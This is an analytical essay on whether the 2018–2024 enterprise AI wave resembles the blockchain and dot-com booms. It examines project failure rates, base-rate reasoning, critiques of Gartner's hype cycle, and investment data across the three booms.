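# Does the 2018–2024 Enterprise AI Wave Resemble Earlier Hype Cycles? Blockchain, Dot-coms and Base Rates of Failure

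## What is being compared, and what counts as failure

Enterprise AI is artificial intelligence that established organisations buy or build for their own operations, such as a bank's fraud detector, a retailer's demand forecast or an insurer's customer-service chatbot. Companies spent heavily on it between 2018 and 2024, while surveys repeatedly reported that most of their AI projects failed. Some observers took this as a sign that AI was repeating the boom in blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, or the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Others replied that most new things fail, so AI's record is normal. The two camps mostly quote the same surveys, but they disagree about what to compare AI projects with and, often without noticing, about what failed.

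### The wave in two phases

From 2018 to 2022 enterprise AI mostly meant predictive machine learning, software that learns patterns from past records to forecast or classify, for instance which customers will leave. The US Census Bureau asked about it in a survey mailed to some 850,000 firms in June 2018. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) estimates from the answers that 2.9% of firms used machine learning and 0.7% were testing it. The share with some form of AI was 6.6% when machine vision, voice recognition, natural language processing and automated guided vehicles were included. This may be an overestimate, because machine shops reported some of the heaviest use of machine learning, and Zolas and colleagues wonder whether some respondents misread the word "machine".

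The consultancy McKinsey got very different numbers. In its *Global AI Survey*, 47% of respondents in 2018 and 58% in 2019 said their organisations had built at least one AI capability into a process or product. Zolas and colleagues attribute much of the gap to sampling, since private surveys lean towards large companies and the Census sample contains many tiny ones.

The generative phase began when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and companies adopted it widely from 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on McKinsey's later surveys, puts the share of organisations using AI at 55% in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. If the 2019 and 2023 figures are comparable, adoption was no higher in 2023 than in 2019, then jumped in 2024.

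Expectations jumped too. In March 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would eliminate or degrade 300 million jobs. Eighteen months later an article from the University of South Australia (2024) listed cancelled projects, including McDonald's attempt to automate drive-through ordering and government systems for summarising public submissions. In July 2025 a group at Project NANDA, an MIT research initiative, published the 95% failure figure that has dominated the argument since. In October 2026 Nanu (2026) still complained in *Are you still piloting?* that many AI projects never reach regular use.

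### Two readings of the same failures

A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, with each block of records linked mathematically to the others, so that nobody can alter an old entry without the other computers detecting it. Companies hoped to use it to avoid paying intermediaries when doing business with one another, as NIST, the US standards agency, explained in January 2018, and to avoid reconciling separate databases. Enterprise blockchain is the version that companies run for themselves, usually open only to approved members. The dot-com boom was the late-1990s rush of money into internet companies, which ended when their share prices began to collapse in 2000.

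In *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy* (republished by Asia Times), the marketing lecturer Lipnickas (2025) argues that the AI boom resembles the blockchain one. In 2017, the drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain and its shares rose 400% overnight, although it had no blockchain product. Lipnickas sees the same thing happening from 2023. BuzzFeed's shares more than doubled after the media company announced AI-made quizzes. The payments firm Klarna replaced 700 workers with a chatbot, but customer satisfaction fell and it started rehiring people in 2025.

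These cases show that managers and investors behaved in 2023 much as they had in 2017, but not that AI will end up as useful, or as marginal, as blockchain. Lipnickas sees transformative potential in AI and expects it to settle into suitable uses, as blockchain did in the trading of tokenised assets. Anecdotes about rushed launches support the modest claim that companies are wasting money in a familiar way, but not the much stronger claim that the technology itself will disappoint.

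Utley's *Update Your Priors* supports the opposite reading with failure rates from outside AI. It says that about 93% of drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval and half of new products miss their targets. It also says that three quarters of deployments fail for enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs a company's accounts, stock and orders. Utley argues that anyone shocked that 95% of AI projects fail never understood innovation. *Experts say the high failure rate in AI adoption isn’t a bug* (Smith, 2025) reports that three panellists made the same argument at a conference in October 2025. Karin Klein, a venture investor, compared AI adoption to learning to ride a bike. Jessica Wu, who runs an AI automation start-up, put the historical success rate of large enterprise technology at around 10% or lower. The third panellist was a Microsoft executive, so all three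 worked for companies that sell or fund AI.

Utley gives no sources, and the listed failure rates of 50%, 75% and 93% do not support the general baseline for innovation of about 95% that Utley then states. That baseline is higher than any rate on the list and identical to the AI figure under discussion, so the AI result looks normal because it is being compared with itself.

### Projects, firms, investments and technologies

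A project is one attempt to put one system to use. A firm may run dozens of projects, and it may buy AI or sell it. An investment is money someone puts in, hoping to get it back with a profit. A technology is the general method they all rely on. Any one of these can fail while the others do well.

A firm can succeed with AI even if most of its AI projects fail. If it drops nineteen of twenty pilots and the twentieth saves enough to pay for them all, its project failure rate is 95%, but its overall investment has paid off. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examines 51 AI deployments that delivered measurable value, and in 61% of them an earlier AI project had failed first. One professional services company got AI recruiting to work only on its second try, having ignored bias the first time and assumed that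 the software would fix a process that needed redesigning. Because the study selected successful deployments, the 61% shows that firms can succeed after a failed project, but not how often they do.

Large companies also show this gap. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, the source of the 95% figure, found that firms with over $100 million in revenue ran the most pilots but turned the smallest share of them into scaled systems. Stanford HAI, again using McKinsey's data, reports that larger companies were the most likely to have reached the scaling phase. These findings can both be true, because a company that runs many pilots will have many failures and a better chance of at least one success.

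An investment can even more easily succeed or fail regardless of how the technology does. Anyone who held Long Island Iced Tea shares before the company changed its name and sold them the day after made a profit with no technology involved. In the dot-com boom, shareholders lost fortunes on internet companies, but the internet went on to reach nearly everyone. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have historically kept only about 3% of the total social returns from major technologies. If that is roughly right, buyers and users collect most of the benefit, and a technology can succeed while most of the firms selling it lose money. Some of those firms will exit, meaning that they stop operating, and others will survive but disappoint their investors, which people also call failure.

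Writers have applied the 95% figure to nearly all of these units. Within a single document, Challapally and colleagues write that 95% of organisations get zero return, that 5% of integrated pilots extract millions in value, that 5% of custom tools reach production, and that enterprise AI "solutions" have a 95% failure rate. Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune in August 2025 that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue acceleration. A week later, Redmond Channel Partner's *Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Deliver ROI* (2025) applied the figure to investments. Utley applies it to projects. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

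### When a project counts as failed

Failure rates depend as much on the stage at which failure is counted as on the unit. A company may evaluate a tool but never try it, or stop after a pilot (a limited trial). It may also put the system into production (regular use in real operations) but see no measurable profit, or abandon it later.

Calling the earliest of these outcomes a failure seems wrong to most people once they notice it. Challapally and colleagues quote a chief information officer who had seen dozens of demonstrations in a year and found one or two of them useful. The officer was shopping, like someone who tries on ten coats and buys one.

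Yet these non-purchases are inside the famous number. For AI tools built for a specific task, Challapally and colleagues report that 60% of organisations evaluated them, 20% ran a pilot and 5% reached production. The 95% is what remains when the 5% is set against all organisations, including the 40% that never looked. Other denominators give other answers:

| Organisations counted | Share that reached production |
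|---|---|
| All organisations | 5% |
| Those that evaluated a tool | about 8% |
| Those that ran a pilot | 25% |

So of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, three quarters did not reach production. That is still a poor result, but much better than a failure rate of nineteen in twenty. The other 25% is a share of organisations rather than of pilots, so an organisation that ran ten pilots, only one of which reached production, counts as a success. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the corresponding shares were 80%, 50% and 40%, so four in five of the organisations that tried them kept them.

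A stalled pilot is closer to what people picture as a "failed AI project", though some pilots succeed by showing cheaply that an idea is bad, and others are only slow. Challapally and colleagues found that large enterprises took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. Their research ran from January to June 2025, so at that pace, a pilot that a large company began in January would not have been fully implemented before the research ended.

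Profit is a stricter test than production, and it is harder on some tools than others. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company told Challapally and colleagues that a faster purchasing tool might get scientists their equipment sooner, an effect too many steps removed from the accounts to measure. A sales tool doesn't have this problem. The study also defines success in two ways. Its summary describes the 5% as tools that reached production, but a note to the chart counts only tools that users or executives credited with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that staff use every day to modest effect would meet only the first definition.

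Later abandonment is the hardest outcome to catch with a single survey. Any survey of systems in production in 2024 would have counted Klarna's chatbot as a success, but by mid-2025 the company was rehiring and the chatbot looked like a mistake. Pereira and colleagues accepted only cases with at least three months of sustained use, which filters out launches that collapse at once but not reversals in the second year.

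### Base rates and what a failure rate can show

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group, called the reference class. Utley explains why it matters with a medical test that is 99.9% accurate for a disease that affects one person in a million. Among a million people tested, about 1,000 healthy people will test positive, compared with one who is ill. Because the disease is so rare, someone who tests positive is still very unlikely to have it.

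The reference class is hard to choose because an AI pilot is a corporate IT project, an innovation project and a bet on a fashionable technology, and each description has its own failure rate. No rule picks the right one, but we can reasonably require that members of the class resemble the case in whatever drives the outcome, and that nobody chose them for how they turned out. The blockchain argument does poorly on the second requirement. Lipnickas appeals to readers who remember the lofty promises of technologies that have since faded, and a list of faded technologies contains no successes. Utley's drugs and product launches do poorly on the first. A drug candidate fails because it does not work in the body, whereas Challapally and colleagues and Pereira and colleagues both trace AI failures largely to how organisations fit the tools into their work.

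The two arguments also use different units, since Utley's rates describe projects and the strong form of the blockchain argument is about a technology. Inferring a failed technology from failed projects requires Bayes' rule. Under that rule, how far evidence should move a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Say that, before seeing any survey, an observer gives a new technology a 30% chance of proving widely useful. Call that outcome $U$. Let $F$ be the observation that most early pilots fail. Useful technologies have messy beginnings, so suppose that $F$ has a 90% chance of turning up even if the technology will prove useful, and a 95% chance if it will not. Then

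$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.270}{0.935} \approx 0.29$$

Out of 1,000 such technologies, 300 would prove useful, and 270 of those would have mostly failed pilots. Of the 700 that would not prove useful, 665 would also have mostly failed pilots. That makes 935 technologies with mostly failed pilots, of which 270, or 29%, would prove useful. Seeing mostly failed pilots therefore lowers the estimated chance that a technology is useful by about one percentage point, from 30% to 29%.

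The conclusion depends on the assumption that 90% of useful technologies go through a period of mostly failed pilots. If the right figure were 30%, the same evidence would cut the initial 30% belief to 12%. The blockchain argument therefore rests on a premise its supporters rarely state, that successful technologies look clearly better than this in their early years. The normal-failure argument can show that the failures are weak evidence against AI, but it provides no evidence for AI, so an observer who began at 30% for other reasons stays at roughly 30%.

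Ten independent findings of the same strength would lower the 30% to about 20%, but ten articles about one MIT report should count as one finding.

The project failure rate is the right base rate to start from for a manager deciding whether to pay for the next pilot, though not necessarily for someone judging the technology. If 95% of projects fail, a company has to run about 14 independent pilots for an even chance of at least one working system, compared with three if 75% fail.

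## The hype cycle model and the tests of it

The blockchain argument holds only if successful technologies had clearly better early years than AI has had. The hype cycle, the best-known model of how new technology spreads, implies that they did not. On this curve, which the research firm Gartner publishes for corporate technology buyers, nearly every new technology disappoints people before it becomes useful. If the curve is accurate, AI had to go through a wave of failed pilots, and we can learn little from the failures about where it will end up.

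### The curve and what it measures

The curve climbs steeply to a peak, falls into a trough, then rises more gently to a plateau. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, by the Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn (2003), links each stretch to events in the market. A breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release starts the cycle, at a point Gartner called the technology trigger and now calls the innovation trigger. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist at this stage. The press then speculates about the technology's effects, and a few adventurous companies run pilots with expensive, awkward first-generation products. Bluetooth headsets, for example, cost $200 in 2002, although the price of the chips inside was falling toward about $5.

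At the peak of inflated expectations, start-ups crowd in to profit from the attention and some early investors look to sell. Most companies are still only reading about the technology. Then the faults of the first products become obvious, some early trials fail in public, and the technology slides into the trough of disillusionment. Reporters lose interest and publish little beyond a few cautionary tales, while weaker vendors merge or close. The surviving vendors keep improving their products, and some early customers already benefit. On the slope of enlightenment, companies learn where the technology works, and vendors release second- and third-generation versions. Often well under 5% of the potential market has adopted the technology at the start of this slope, and about 30% has adopted it when the plateau of productivity begins.

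Linden and Fenn labelled the horizontal axis maturity and the vertical axis visibility. In Gartner's later *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of that year's AI report, the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to proven value over time. Neither vertical axis measures the quality of the technology. Heights also cannot be compared between technologies, because each has its own scale. Linden and Fenn note that mesh networking, which mattered mainly to wireless network operators, could be at the very top of its curve and still get less attention than web services.

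Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve by weighing its hype and maturity and agreeing on a position, not by applying a formula. Their evidence includes stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Linden and Fenn add that hype counts for most early on, while performance and adoption count for more later. A position before the trough therefore mostly reflects excitement, while one after it mostly reflects performance and adoption, so a technology can hardly get onto the slope without having begun to succeed.

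Each technology on a chart also has a "years to plateau" label: less than two, two to five, five to ten, more than ten, or "obsolete before plateau" for one that Gartner expects to fail or lose to a rival. Under Linden and Fenn's definition, "five to ten years" is a forecast of how long it will take for around 30% of the intended users to adopt the technology, not of whether any of them will make money from it.

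Gartner's estimates of how long a technology takes to complete the cycle range from two years to 30. Linden and Fenn gave two to four years for "fast-track" technologies such as text messaging, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for "long-fuse" ones such as email. Gartner's 2025 material gives three to five years as common. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, and that customer relationship management software took about 20. With a range this wide, almost no delay counts as evidence against the model, because a technology that has spent a decade in the trough may have failed or may be long-fuse.

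Linden and Fenn also describe technologies that leave the standard path. "Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghost" technologies work, but too few people want them, so they linger in the trough until they become obsolete or return inside other products. "Extinct" technologies lose to a competitor, and "fast-track" ones skip the peak and the trough. Technologies do behave in all these ways, so it is sensible to allow for them, but then the only thing left to test is how often technologies follow the standard path. Gartner still claims that most do, and in the Japanese abstract of its guide to the charts, the analyst Hideaki Horiuchi says that most innovations pass from excessive expectations through disillusionment to mainstream adoption.

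### From Fosdick's two curves to Gartner's one

Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in a 1995 Gartner report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. The underlying idea came from *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992), an article for managers of corporate computing departments. Fosdick drew two curves for a technology that succeeds. The usability curve showed how useful the technology was to those departments, and the publicity curve showed how much attention it got, which could be measured by counting the trade-press articles, conferences and advertisements that used its vocabulary. Publicity peaked well before usefulness did.

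Fosdick's clearest example is DB2, IBM's database software. IBM announced it in 1983, it became usable in 1987, and by 1990 it dominated its market. The press covered it most between 1983 and 1985. By the time 6,000 sites depended on it, conferences were covering other topics. Fosdick admitted having no quantitative proof of the pattern, only the histories of prominent software from the previous dozen years.

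Fosdick was describing technologies that succeed, but Gartner applied the shape to new technologies in general. Fosdick also plotted usefulness on a separate line, so a reader could see when a heavily publicised technology was not useful. Gartner merged the two into a single line, and because that line turns upwards after the trough, it suggests that publicity eventually becomes usefulness. The blockchain critic David Gerard objects that Gartner presumes technologies will generally recover, which Fosdick never did.

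Another of Fosdick's cases was expert systems, an earlier wave of enterprise AI in which programs applied rules taken from human specialists. *Fortune* ran articles in the mid-1980s predicting that expert systems would transform commercial computing by 1990. Instead they became a useful niche tool, and companies adopted them widely only after vendors had made them work with ordinary business software. Linden and Fenn later listed them among the technologies that had shrunk to niches. This outcome falls between a collapse and the full recovery at the right of the chart. It is easy to overlook in arguments over whether AI will turn out like the internet or like blockchain.

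Fosdick attributed the early publicity to the interests of the people who produce it. The trade press needs headlines, vendors need the current buzzwords, and industry analysts earn more from a talk on trends than from one on mature products. Fosdick acknowledged that he was an analyst himself. Gartner does the same work on a far larger scale. Its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* reports that the firm produces more than 130 hype cycles a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, and the full research is for paying clients. The firm's income depends on companies worrying about new technology, which is a reason to want outsiders to test the curve, though it doesn't make the curve wrong.

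### What the tests found

The curve combines the claim that expectations rise and then fall with the claim that the technology later recovers. The evidence for the rise and fall is decent. In 2012 Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs analysed several thousand public expressions of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three biofuel technologies they followed, according to *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023). That review found that most research on the hype cycle is confirmatory, meaning that researchers look for peaks in patents, news coverage or online searches and find them. This is weaker support than it sounds, because researchers who start from a famous technology will usually find a period when attention to it rose.

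Gartner's placements of technologies on the cycle have done worse. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined how Gartner had treated the 46 technologies on its energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. They then checked three in detail: tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure public interest, and compared the results with Gartner's method. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

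Three technologies from one sector are too few to estimate how often the cycle occurs, but fewer cases are enough to support the criticism of the method. If outsiders cannot calculate a technology's position on the curve from data, they cannot tell whether it moved because the technology changed or because the analysts changed their minds.

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the stages in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies in its reports. They proposed keeping the idea of hype but dropping the separate curve, and marking episodes of hype on the ordinary S-curve of adoption, on which a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Different groups could then have different peaks. Engineers and early adopters follow technical publications, while late adopters follow the general press, so a technology can already be familiar to the first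 group when the second has just heard of it.

Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, ran the most direct check by tracing what became of the entries on two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts. His review, published by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), opens with three different outcomes from the 1995 chart: object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarks on it, emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition took decades longer to mature than expected. Icon Ventures summarised how Gartner's placements had held up as "Not that well." Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle. The Economist, in a 2024 analysis, also called the full cycle rare.

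Tests based on old charts can overcount failures, because a technology's name can disappear when it merges into something else or gets a new label, as well as when it dies. Linden and Fenn record that machine learning joined with statistical regression in the 1990s to become data mining, so anyone tracking the name "machine learning" could have wrongly recorded a failure. The true share of technologies that never recover is therefore uncertain. Still, the burden of proof is on Gartner, which claims that *most* innovations complete the cycle, and none of these tests supports that claim.

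### Why the curve looks right anyway

Many people find the curve convincing from experience, probably owing a good deal to what they remember. Railway shares boomed and crashed in Britain in the 1840s, and internet shares did the same around 2000. Both technologies went on to change ordinary life, so their crashes are remembered as temporary setbacks. A technology that never recovers from its crash leaves nothing in daily use to remind people of it. Mullany calls this survivor bias and adds hindsight bias, our tendency to remember our past predictions as better than they were.

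The distortion can be large. In an invented example, 100 technologies go through a boom and a crash, and 30 of them recover. Years later, people remember 27 of the recoveries but only 7 of the 70 failures. Judging from those 34 cases, they would put the recovery rate at 79%, when it was actually 30%.

Gartner's charts may add a further layer of selection. Gerard points out that later editions drop some technologies and add others. The smartphone appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. If Gartner adds technologies that are already doing well and drops ones that are not, the right-hand half of the chart will fill with successes even if recovery is rare. The same caution applies to anyone who defends AI's failed pilots by saying that the internet had a crash too, because the internet is one of the 27.

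### A guide to timing, and its use as an excuse

Gartner argues that companies tend to buy when everyone is excited and give up when everyone is disappointed, and that knowing this pattern may help them resist both. Linden and Fenn say that at the peak, only technologies of strategic importance deserve early adoption, and that in the trough a company should start looking, because solid products and real experience are becoming available. Gartner adjusts the advice to a company's appetite for risk. Bold companies can move early if they accept that some bets will fail, moderate ones should insist on a cost-benefit analysis, and others can wait until someone else has shown tangible value. For choosing between technologies, Linden and Fenn recommend other tools, such as scorecards that rate the options against each other.

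The hype cycle's warning against buying at the peak is good advice whether or not the technology recovers, since a company that stays out of a technology that later fails has lost nothing. The advice about the trough is harder to defend, because a fall in expectations is only a "trough" if a rise follows. Gerard found that Bitcoin and blockchain promoters often used the curve to explain away failure, saying that the technology was in its seasonal dip and that a rise came next. Gerard objects that the trough is exactly when there is no evidence that the technology has any substance.

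Gerard is less fair to Gartner in treating the 2018 label "obsolete before plateau" as the firm's first admission that technologies can fail. The 2003 document already included ghosts and extinct technologies. But few people who use the curve have read that document, and the picture they have seen has no branch for technologies that fail.

Fosdick offered a better way than the curve to tell whether a technology is recovering or dying. He advised buyers to ask for companies that have used it successfully, and to check them. An independent users' group is another good sign, since people rarely organise around a product they have abandoned. Conferences run for profit are not evidence of recovery, because they thrive on technologies nobody uses yet. Judged this way, enterprise AI was in better condition by 2026 than the 95% figure suggests, since Pereira and colleagues examined 51 working deployments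 of the kind Fosdick told buyers to look for.

### Hype as a cause

This section has so far treated hype as a poor signal of whether a technology will succeed, but hype may also affect whether it succeeds. The sociologists Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argued this in 2006, when they set out the "sociology of expectations". Shi and Herniman quote their description of expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future", meaning that people who voice a hope for a technology are already doing something to bring it about.

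The mechanism is clearest where several parties have to act together. Nobody wants to build hydrogen stations without hydrogen cars, or the cars without the stations. If everyone expects fuel cells to arrive, each party can invest on the assumption that the others will. Konrad found that a shared expectation can become a social fact that people take for granted. Companies then feel pressure to join in, and developers get a protected space to work in before they have results. Alkemade and Suurs add that early on there are few ways to measure what a technology can do, so decisions rest on promises about its future performance.

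Investors strengthen the effect. Issues in Science and Technology's *What’s Behind Technological Hype?* draws on the economist Robert Shiller's account of stock market booms, in which each price rise looks like evidence that prices will keep rising and so attracts more buyers. Although the reasoning is circular, the money pays for engineers and pilots. Fosdick saw something similar with the operating system UNIX. The press promoted it in the early 1980s, long before it suited business use. Vendors responded by adding the security and administration features it lacked, and it was ready for business use by the end of the decade.

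Konrad notes that disappointing project results, a competing technology or a turn in the financial markets may also make expectations collapse, and a technology that needed a few more years of funding may then not get it. Gartner's chart is part of this process. Steinert and Leifer describe its strong influence on large companies' technology strategy and investment, and Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) describe its prominent influence on investors. If a technology's placement on the chart drives buyers away, the placement will look accurate afterwards partly because it had that effect. The size of the effect is hard to measure, since nobody can observe the same technology with and without its place on the chart.

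Hype alone does not make a technology succeed, though. Blockchain had plenty of hype, along with money and corporate partners, but few enterprise blockchain projects got into regular use. The success of UNIX also depended on a product that improved when vendors spent money on it and on customers who wanted the improved version. Whether AI resembles UNIX in these respects matters much more than whether it has been hyped.

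### Where Gartner put blockchain and AI

In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed AI among both the phoenix technologies and the long-fuse technologies that seem to be forever emerging. AI was fashionable again by 2016, when machine learning and blockchain were close together near the peak of Gartner's emerging-technologies chart. Over the following decade machine learning became a routine part of business software, and enterprise blockchain mostly did not. A manager relying only on the 2016 chart could not have told which to back.

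In 2019 Gartner published a separate hype cycle for blockchain and estimated that most blockchain technologies were five to ten years away from a transformational effect, which means between 2024 and 2029. The forecast has not failed yet, but for most of a decade it has been little help to companies deciding whether to keep paying for blockchain pilots.

Generative AI appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report in 2020, two years before ChatGPT (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*). It was at the top of the AI chart in 2023 and close to the edge of the trough by mid-2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner's June 2024 report, quoted by 404 Media, said that generative AI had mostly "yet to deliver its anticipated business value". In August, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI was past the peak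 because businesses were turning from excitement about the models to uses that earn a return.

Gartner was right about the mood, and a year later the 95% figure was widely quoted. But newspapers were already reporting the disappointment by the summer of 2024, so the placement was closer to a description than a forecast. A harder test is whether a technology's position in one year was a good guide to its position in the next. Cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, were on the slope of enlightenment in 2023, but Gartner moved them back into the trough in 2024. It explained that many new services used generative AI and had trouble with capacity, reliability, frequent model updates and fluctuating costs, which it thought might be growing pains. This explanation is fair, and it shows that the products under a label can change while the label stays the same. A company that bought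 these services in 2023 because they seemed past their early problems would have faced similar problems again within a year.

By 2026 generative AI had its own hype cycle chart, with technologies at different stages, so there was no longer a single answer to whether it had left the trough. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, lists large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the most mature entry and shows assistants and applications built on generative AI as due to reach the plateau soon. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are much less established. In October Gartner (2026) reported that only 17% of organisations had deployed them, although more than 60% expected to within two years.

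If assistants reach the plateau in 2027, generative AI will have taken about seven years from its 2020 appearance, within the five to eight years Linden and Fenn give for a normal technology. The adoption figures fit much less well. The 2003 account has almost no adoption at the peak and under 5% at the start of the slope, but in McKinsey's surveys 55% of organisations were using AI in 2023, the peak year. Although those surveys lean towards large companies and count every kind of AI, only a huge correction would bring the figure near 5%. In Challapally and colleagues' data, 40% of organisations had put general-purpose chatbots into use, which is already past the 30% at which the plateau is supposed to start. The curve places widespread use years after widespread disappointment, but here they came at the same time.

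Linden and Fenn's lists of what makes a technology fast or slow explain the data better than their curve does. Technologies spread quickly when they are simple to use, run on equipment people already have, come from strong vendors and pass rapidly from consumers to companies. ChatGPT met all these conditions. Technologies spread slowly when they need scarce skills or major changes to business processes. Task-specific AI tools, which few organisations had got into production, often need both. On the long-fuse timetable, such tools could take one or two decades to spread. Most pilots in 2025 failed, which one would expect both in that case and if the tools never catch on.

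## Investment and stock-market data from the dot-com, blockchain and AI booms

Expectations are hard to measure, but for each boom we can see from financial records roughly how much investors put in, how fast they pulled out, and what customers were paying in the meantime.

### Three booms in figures

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) follows the dot-com boom from 9 August 1995, when the browser maker Netscape first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The boom ended on 10 March 2000, when the technology-heavy NASDAQ share index peaked. The blockchain amounts below are venture capital estimates by Galaxy, a cryptocurrency investment firm. Venture capital is money that specialised funds put into young private companies in exchange for shares. For AI, Stanford HAI adds up acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment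 and public share offerings.

| | Dot-com | Blockchain | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | August 1995 to March 2000 | Bitcoin price peaks in December 2017 and November 2021 | Investment peak in 2021, new record in 2025 |
| Money at the height | $15.1bn promised to internet venture funds, fourth quarter of 1999 | A little over $30bn a year, 2021 and 2022 | $361bn in 2021 |
| Money at the bottom | $283m, third quarter of 2001 | About $10bn in 2023 | $201bn in 2023 |
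| Fall in money | 98% | About two thirds | 44%, then recovery |
| Fall in market prices | 77% (NASDAQ, to September 2002) | About 77% (Bitcoin, to November 2022) | Nothing comparable by November 2026 |
| Concentration | 138 of 788 start-ups in one sample got about 90% of the money | Mostly cryptocurrency firms, such as exchanges | One deal made up 12% of private investment in 2025 |

The declines are not strictly comparable. The dot-com figures compare individual quarters and measure commitments to venture funds, while the AI figures measure completed deals over whole years, which smooths out sudden drops. Most of the blockchain money went to cryptocurrency businesses, so it is poor evidence about the ledgers that companies tried to run themselves.

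The yearly figures for AI, in billions of dollars, are less smooth than talk of a single AI boom suggests:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 103 | 222 | 361 | 253 | 201 | 253 | 582 |

AI investment has already gone through one bust, which came as interest rates rose and venture funds cut back on almost everything. In 2023, when generative AI was at the top of Gartner's chart, total AI investment was at its lowest since 2019. Investment in generative AI companies rose about eightfold that year, to about $25 billion, but this did not offset the decline elsewhere. The 2018–2024 period therefore includes a boom, a bust and the start of another boom. Total investment in 2025 was 61% above the peak before the bust.

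AI funding is very concentrated. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private AI deals in 2025, 28 of them worth more than $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round accounts for the 12% in the table, and companies in the United States received 83% of the total. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, estimates that AI took about a third of the world's venture money in 2024 and close to half in 2025, whereas blockchain's share peaked below a tenth. A collapse in AI funding would therefore hurt the venture industry far more than the collapse in blockchain funding did.

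The generative AI phase was four years old by November 2026. The dot-com boom reached that age in August 1999, seven months before the peak, but there is no good reason to expect two booms to last equally long.

### How dot-com funding dried up

Although people kept using the internet in 2001, the dot-com column shows a 98% fall, which Goldfarb and colleagues trace to a mistaken belief about strategy. Venture investors had come to think that an internet company should "Get Big Fast", spending heavily to win customers before anyone else could, because the first firm into a market would keep it. Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, dismissed Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart as rivals for this reason in 1999, but eToys later collapsed.

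Their model of how such a belief spreads is a "belief cascade". Each venture investor has a private hint about whether a business should be large or small, and can see what other investors have chosen but not the hints behind their choices. A simplified case with invented numbers shows what happens. Suppose one size is right for internet companies, the two sizes are equally likely at the outset, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Two investors have each followed their own hint and gone large. A third has a hint that says small. The odds in favour of large are then

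$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

which is a 70% chance. The third investor sensibly ignores the hint and goes large too. The fourth learns nothing from that choice, because the third would have gone large whatever the hint had been, and so the fourth copies as well. Hundreds of investors may follow, but all their agreement rests on two hints. Two hints in favour of large are both wrong about 16% of the time, so roughly one such chain in six is heading the wrong way.

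Results would correct the mistake, but they arrive late. During the Christmas season of 1998, the press and investors judged online shops on customers and sales rather than profit, and sales beat a widely quoted forecast of $2.3 billion. A year later, online sales had doubled or trebled again, but few shops had made money, and it was getting difficult to blame start-up problems. In the model, people in a cascade stop learning when they start copying, so a single visible failure can be enough to break it.

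At this point in the model, venture investors move their money to smaller, more careful businesses, but after enough failures the outside investors who fund them withdraw. These outside investors can see that a fund backed start-ups, but not whether the start-ups followed the old strategy or a better one. They also know that venture investors take a share of the gains and bear none of the losses, and so have a reason to gamble. In the paper's worked example, the outside investors leave after seeing four failed projects, by which time the venture investors have already changed course, and return once the newer, smaller projects succeed.

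The dot-com record fits this pattern reasonably well. The average internet deal almost quadrupled in size between early 1996 and the summer of 2000, then returned to its old level by mid-2002. Internet IPOs fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the fourth quarter of 2000. Venture funds still raised $16.5 billion in the two quarters after the market peaked, as one would expect if bad news takes time to outweigh an established belief.

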